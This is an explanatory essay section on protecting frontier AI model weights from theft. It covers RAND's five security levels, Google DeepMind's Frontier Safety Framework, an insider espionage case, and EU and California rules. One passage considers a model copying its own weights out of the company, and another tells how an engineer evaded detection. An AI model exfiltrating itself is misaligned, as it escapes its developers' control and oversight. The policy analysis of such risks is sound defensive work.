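Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warns that access to a model's weights "allows removal of most safeguards". The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, a single theft would permanently end the developer's control over who gets that help.

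### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) made the case for graded protection in a report on securing model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six national security officials. RAND thanks Phil Venables, one of the two Google executives who announced SAIF, for his insights, but cautions that not every expert supported every conclusion.

The report focuses on weights because they are the product of everything that makes a model expensive. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model processes). At that price, $1,000 would buy about 150 million words.

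RAND also considers weights easier to protect than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing someone copying them. Most employees who use a model don't need to read the weights file, so the company can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

The researchers identified 38 ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company that one of the report's authors runs. They then estimated which attacks would be feasible for each of five classes of attacker and defined a security level to match each class:

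| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
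| 5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND describes the attacker classes as points on a continuum. Its feasibility scores are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND suggests measures for each level but says they are not a complete standard.

### How Google adopted graded protection

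Google was considering something similar before RAND published its final report. In September 2023, the UK government asked several AI companies how they handled safety. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), dated 27 October, has a section on securing model weights. The company expected attempts to steal models to increase as the models became more powerful. It described central security teams, round-the-clock monitoring and a team for insider threats. Most of these measures protect all of Google's systems.

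Google DeepMind also said in the letter that it was exploring how to expand its security protocols and SAIF for frontier models. One idea was to sort models into risk categories, with "strict information security" among the possible measures for the riskier ones. The company thought the models of 2023 were unlikely to need this.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, turned the idea into a policy. It defined dangerous capabilities and five grades of security, numbered 0 to 4. Grade 0 was ordinary industry practice. At grade 2, people outside the core research team could not read raw weights on their own, except where the business needed it. At grade 4, almost nobody could access the weights, and the model would run on dedicated hardware with confidential computing. The company did not yet say which capability required which grade.

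It did so in February 2025, when it adopted RAND's levels and recommended the highest ones for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) published a third version in September, which defined dangerous capabilities more precisely and added harmful manipulation to them. The current version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported in late September that it was still the newest.

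| Dangerous capability | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Helping with severe cyberattacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defenses could limit the harm |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | 2+ | Harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
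| Substantially accelerating AI research | 3 | A thief could progress faster to stronger models, though the weights alone would give only part of the benefit |
| Fully automating the work of AI research teams | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities |

Level 2+ is Google's addition. It supplements RAND's level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access, red teams that imitate advanced attackers and a 24-hour incident response team. Earlier versions of the framework recommended plain level 2 for misuse, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

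### Whether theft is mainly a loss of property

Google lists harms to intellectual property, security and privacy in SAIF's entry on model theft, and CoSAI's classification of theft leaves out safety. RAND accepts the commercial motive for protecting weights but also considers the interests of the wider public.

How much a developer should spend on security depends on who would be harmed by a theft. If only the owner of a $200 million model would suffer, the owner can decide how much risk to accept, as it would with any other asset. But if a thief could use the model in an attack that kills thousands of people, most of the harm would fall on others, and a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little. This is the best reason to set the level of protection by what a model can do, and it applies even to a company with an excellent security team.

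The main objection, which Google DeepMind itself raises, is that higher security against theft has limited benefit if public models with weaker protection can do much the same. It calls security a collective-action problem, because one developer's precautions achieve little if an equivalent model is stolen from a rival. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of the field, notes that developers have published the weights of most known Chinese frontier models.

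The objection is persuasive for a model that others have matched, but weak for one well ahead of anything public, which is also the model a thief would most want. Even a lead of several months could be valuable if it gave software companies time to fix the flaws the model can find.

There is little direct evidence on how much harm a theft would cause. RAND counts one definite leak of a leading model, Meta's Llama, and one arguable one, a model from the French company Mistral. Both models were far weaker than those of 2026, so their leaks are poor evidence of the danger to the public.

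### Which attackers to plan for

Google's AI red team expected most attacks on AI systems to be ordinary cybercrime, and Google's threat researchers saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state groups they tracked in 2025. RAND argues that frontier developers should still plan for high-priority operations by states, though commercial companies often don't. The lack of known attacks is only modestly reassuring, because a capable intelligence service would try to leave no trace and would have more reason to attack as models improved.

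Google DeepMind's position is in between. It accepts that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, yet it recommends level 2+, which is not designed to stop them, because defenders could use AI too and stronger security would slow innovation. The argument about defenders depends on how quickly they act. A large bank might patch its systems within days, but a hospital with old equipment could remain exposed for years.

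The reasoning for weapons is also open to question, because the people who steal a model need not be the ones who use it. Google DeepMind argues that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to steal it with the skill of a cybercrime syndicate. But a syndicate could steal the weights to sell them, or publish them after a failed ransom demand, and less skilled people could then download them.

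The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, showed that insiders are a more immediate concern. According to US prosecutors, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. He copied text into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. The stolen trade secrets covered the chips, networking hardware and software in the data centers where Google trains and runs large models. None of the charges involved model weights.

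In December 2023, about five weeks after Google DeepMind had described its insider-threat team to the UK government, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while in China. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up, searched its network records and found the earlier uploads. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

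The case partly supports SAIF, because Google had the records it needed and better use of ordinary monitoring might have exposed the uploads a year earlier. It also supports RAND's view that weights are easier to guard than designs, since weights can run to terabytes, too much to paste into a notes app. But the case also shows that an employee can get around the controls of a company with far more security staff than most. RAND does not expect a system below level 3 to withstand insiders, while Google did not add specific insider measures to its recommendations for misuse until April 2026.

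Google DeepMind also considers whether a model might copy its own weights out of the company. It expects security against thieves to help, but acknowledges that RAND did not design its security levels for this threat. A model that writes code inside the company's network may already have some of the access that an outside attacker would have to gain.

### How much protection is enough

An organization that follows SAIF decides for itself when its controls are good enough. A security level sets a firmer standard because it specifies an attacker that the defenses should stop. The company can then give a red team roughly that attacker's time, skills and budget, and see whether the team gets the weights.

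Google DeepMind's commitment is looser than the table of levels suggests. It adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's measures. It also lets a model fall short of the recommended level if Google judges the model's security adequate, for example because it matches that of other models with similar capabilities. If every leading developer protected its weights poorly, each could meet this standard by citing the others' security. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

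The company allows this flexibility partly because strict security slows research. Staff may have to wait for approval or work on locked-down machines, and a developer that alone accepts these restrictions could fall behind less careful rivals. The company says the whole field would have to adopt level 4 for models that can automate AI research. This is a sensible argument for common rules, but until they exist, the strongest protection depends on what competitors choose to do.

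Timing is a harder problem. RAND argued in 2024 that developers needed to start investing immediately, and to invest far more than they otherwise seemed likely to. Google DeepMind agreed in 2025 that building strong security would take time. Yet under the 2026 framework, it may wait until a model reaches a dangerous capability before choosing specific measures. Waiting could work for a new access rule, but a company can't redesign its chips or data centers in the weeks before a launch.

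Google may not have long to prepare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but said that some parts of the research were becoming automated. This suggests that the company's framework does not yet call for level 3, but may before long.

In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on some level 4 measures. She noted that this information is not public, and her estimate was not specific to Google.

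### Who checks

SAIF's questionnaire relies on an organization's own answers. The Frontier Safety Framework is more demanding, but Google still does most of the checking. Google says its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in), but it does not say who does the testing or promise to publish the results. The GovAI reviewer welcomed level 2+ but criticized the lack of outside accountability. The Framework's governance section is a single paragraph and does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

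The law now adds some outside pressure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Google agreed to sign in July 2025. Signatories must:

- state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state
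- keep a record of every device and location that holds unreleased weights
- restrict and monitor access to those weights
- send their safety framework and reports on their models to the EU's AI Office.

The code exempts a model from its security commitment if someone has already published the weights of a more capable one. Its minimum list of attackers closely matches the two groups that Google's level 2+ covers, so the code probably influenced the April change.

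California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could describe weak protection and still comply with this requirement. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, but the harm could occur months after the theft, when it is largely too late to limit the damage.

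Anthropic and OpenAI published separate documents on how they meet these rules. Google did not, and the GovAI reviewer tentatively approved of that choice, seeing no need for a second framework. A single framework is easier to follow, but it makes the details missing from Google's more important.

Publication rules also work only if companies follow them. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the report it had promised governments. By October 2026 the company was publishing long reports, and the one on Gemini 4 Argon covers independent testing for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks. Those tests measure what the model can do and provide little evidence of how hard it would be to steal. As of December 2026, no outside body appears to have published a test of Google's weight security against RAND's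 levels.

### SAIF's reply

SAIF is for organizations of every kind, most of which hold no frontier weights. An insurer that fine-tunes a public model has little reason to prepare for an attack by a state intelligence service. Buying isolated data centers and specialized hardware would probably leave it less money for the basic measures that protect its customers' records. A single demanding standard for everyone would be wasteful, and many smaller companies would ignore it.

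The stronger levels also build on the same basic controls. Google DeepMind says it protects its models with SAIF and Google's common security infrastructure, and several of its level 2+ measures extend practices that SAIF recommends. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an AI evaluation group, found that 11 developers' policies cover weight security, so frontier developers commonly supplement general security guidance with their own policies.

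This reply works well for the insurer but less well for a new developer whose models are approaching the frontier, because SAIF's questionnaire does not distinguish between the two companies. Google could address this by adding a question about whether a stolen copy could help someone cause severe harm, and directing anyone who answers yes to the Frontier Safety Framework.
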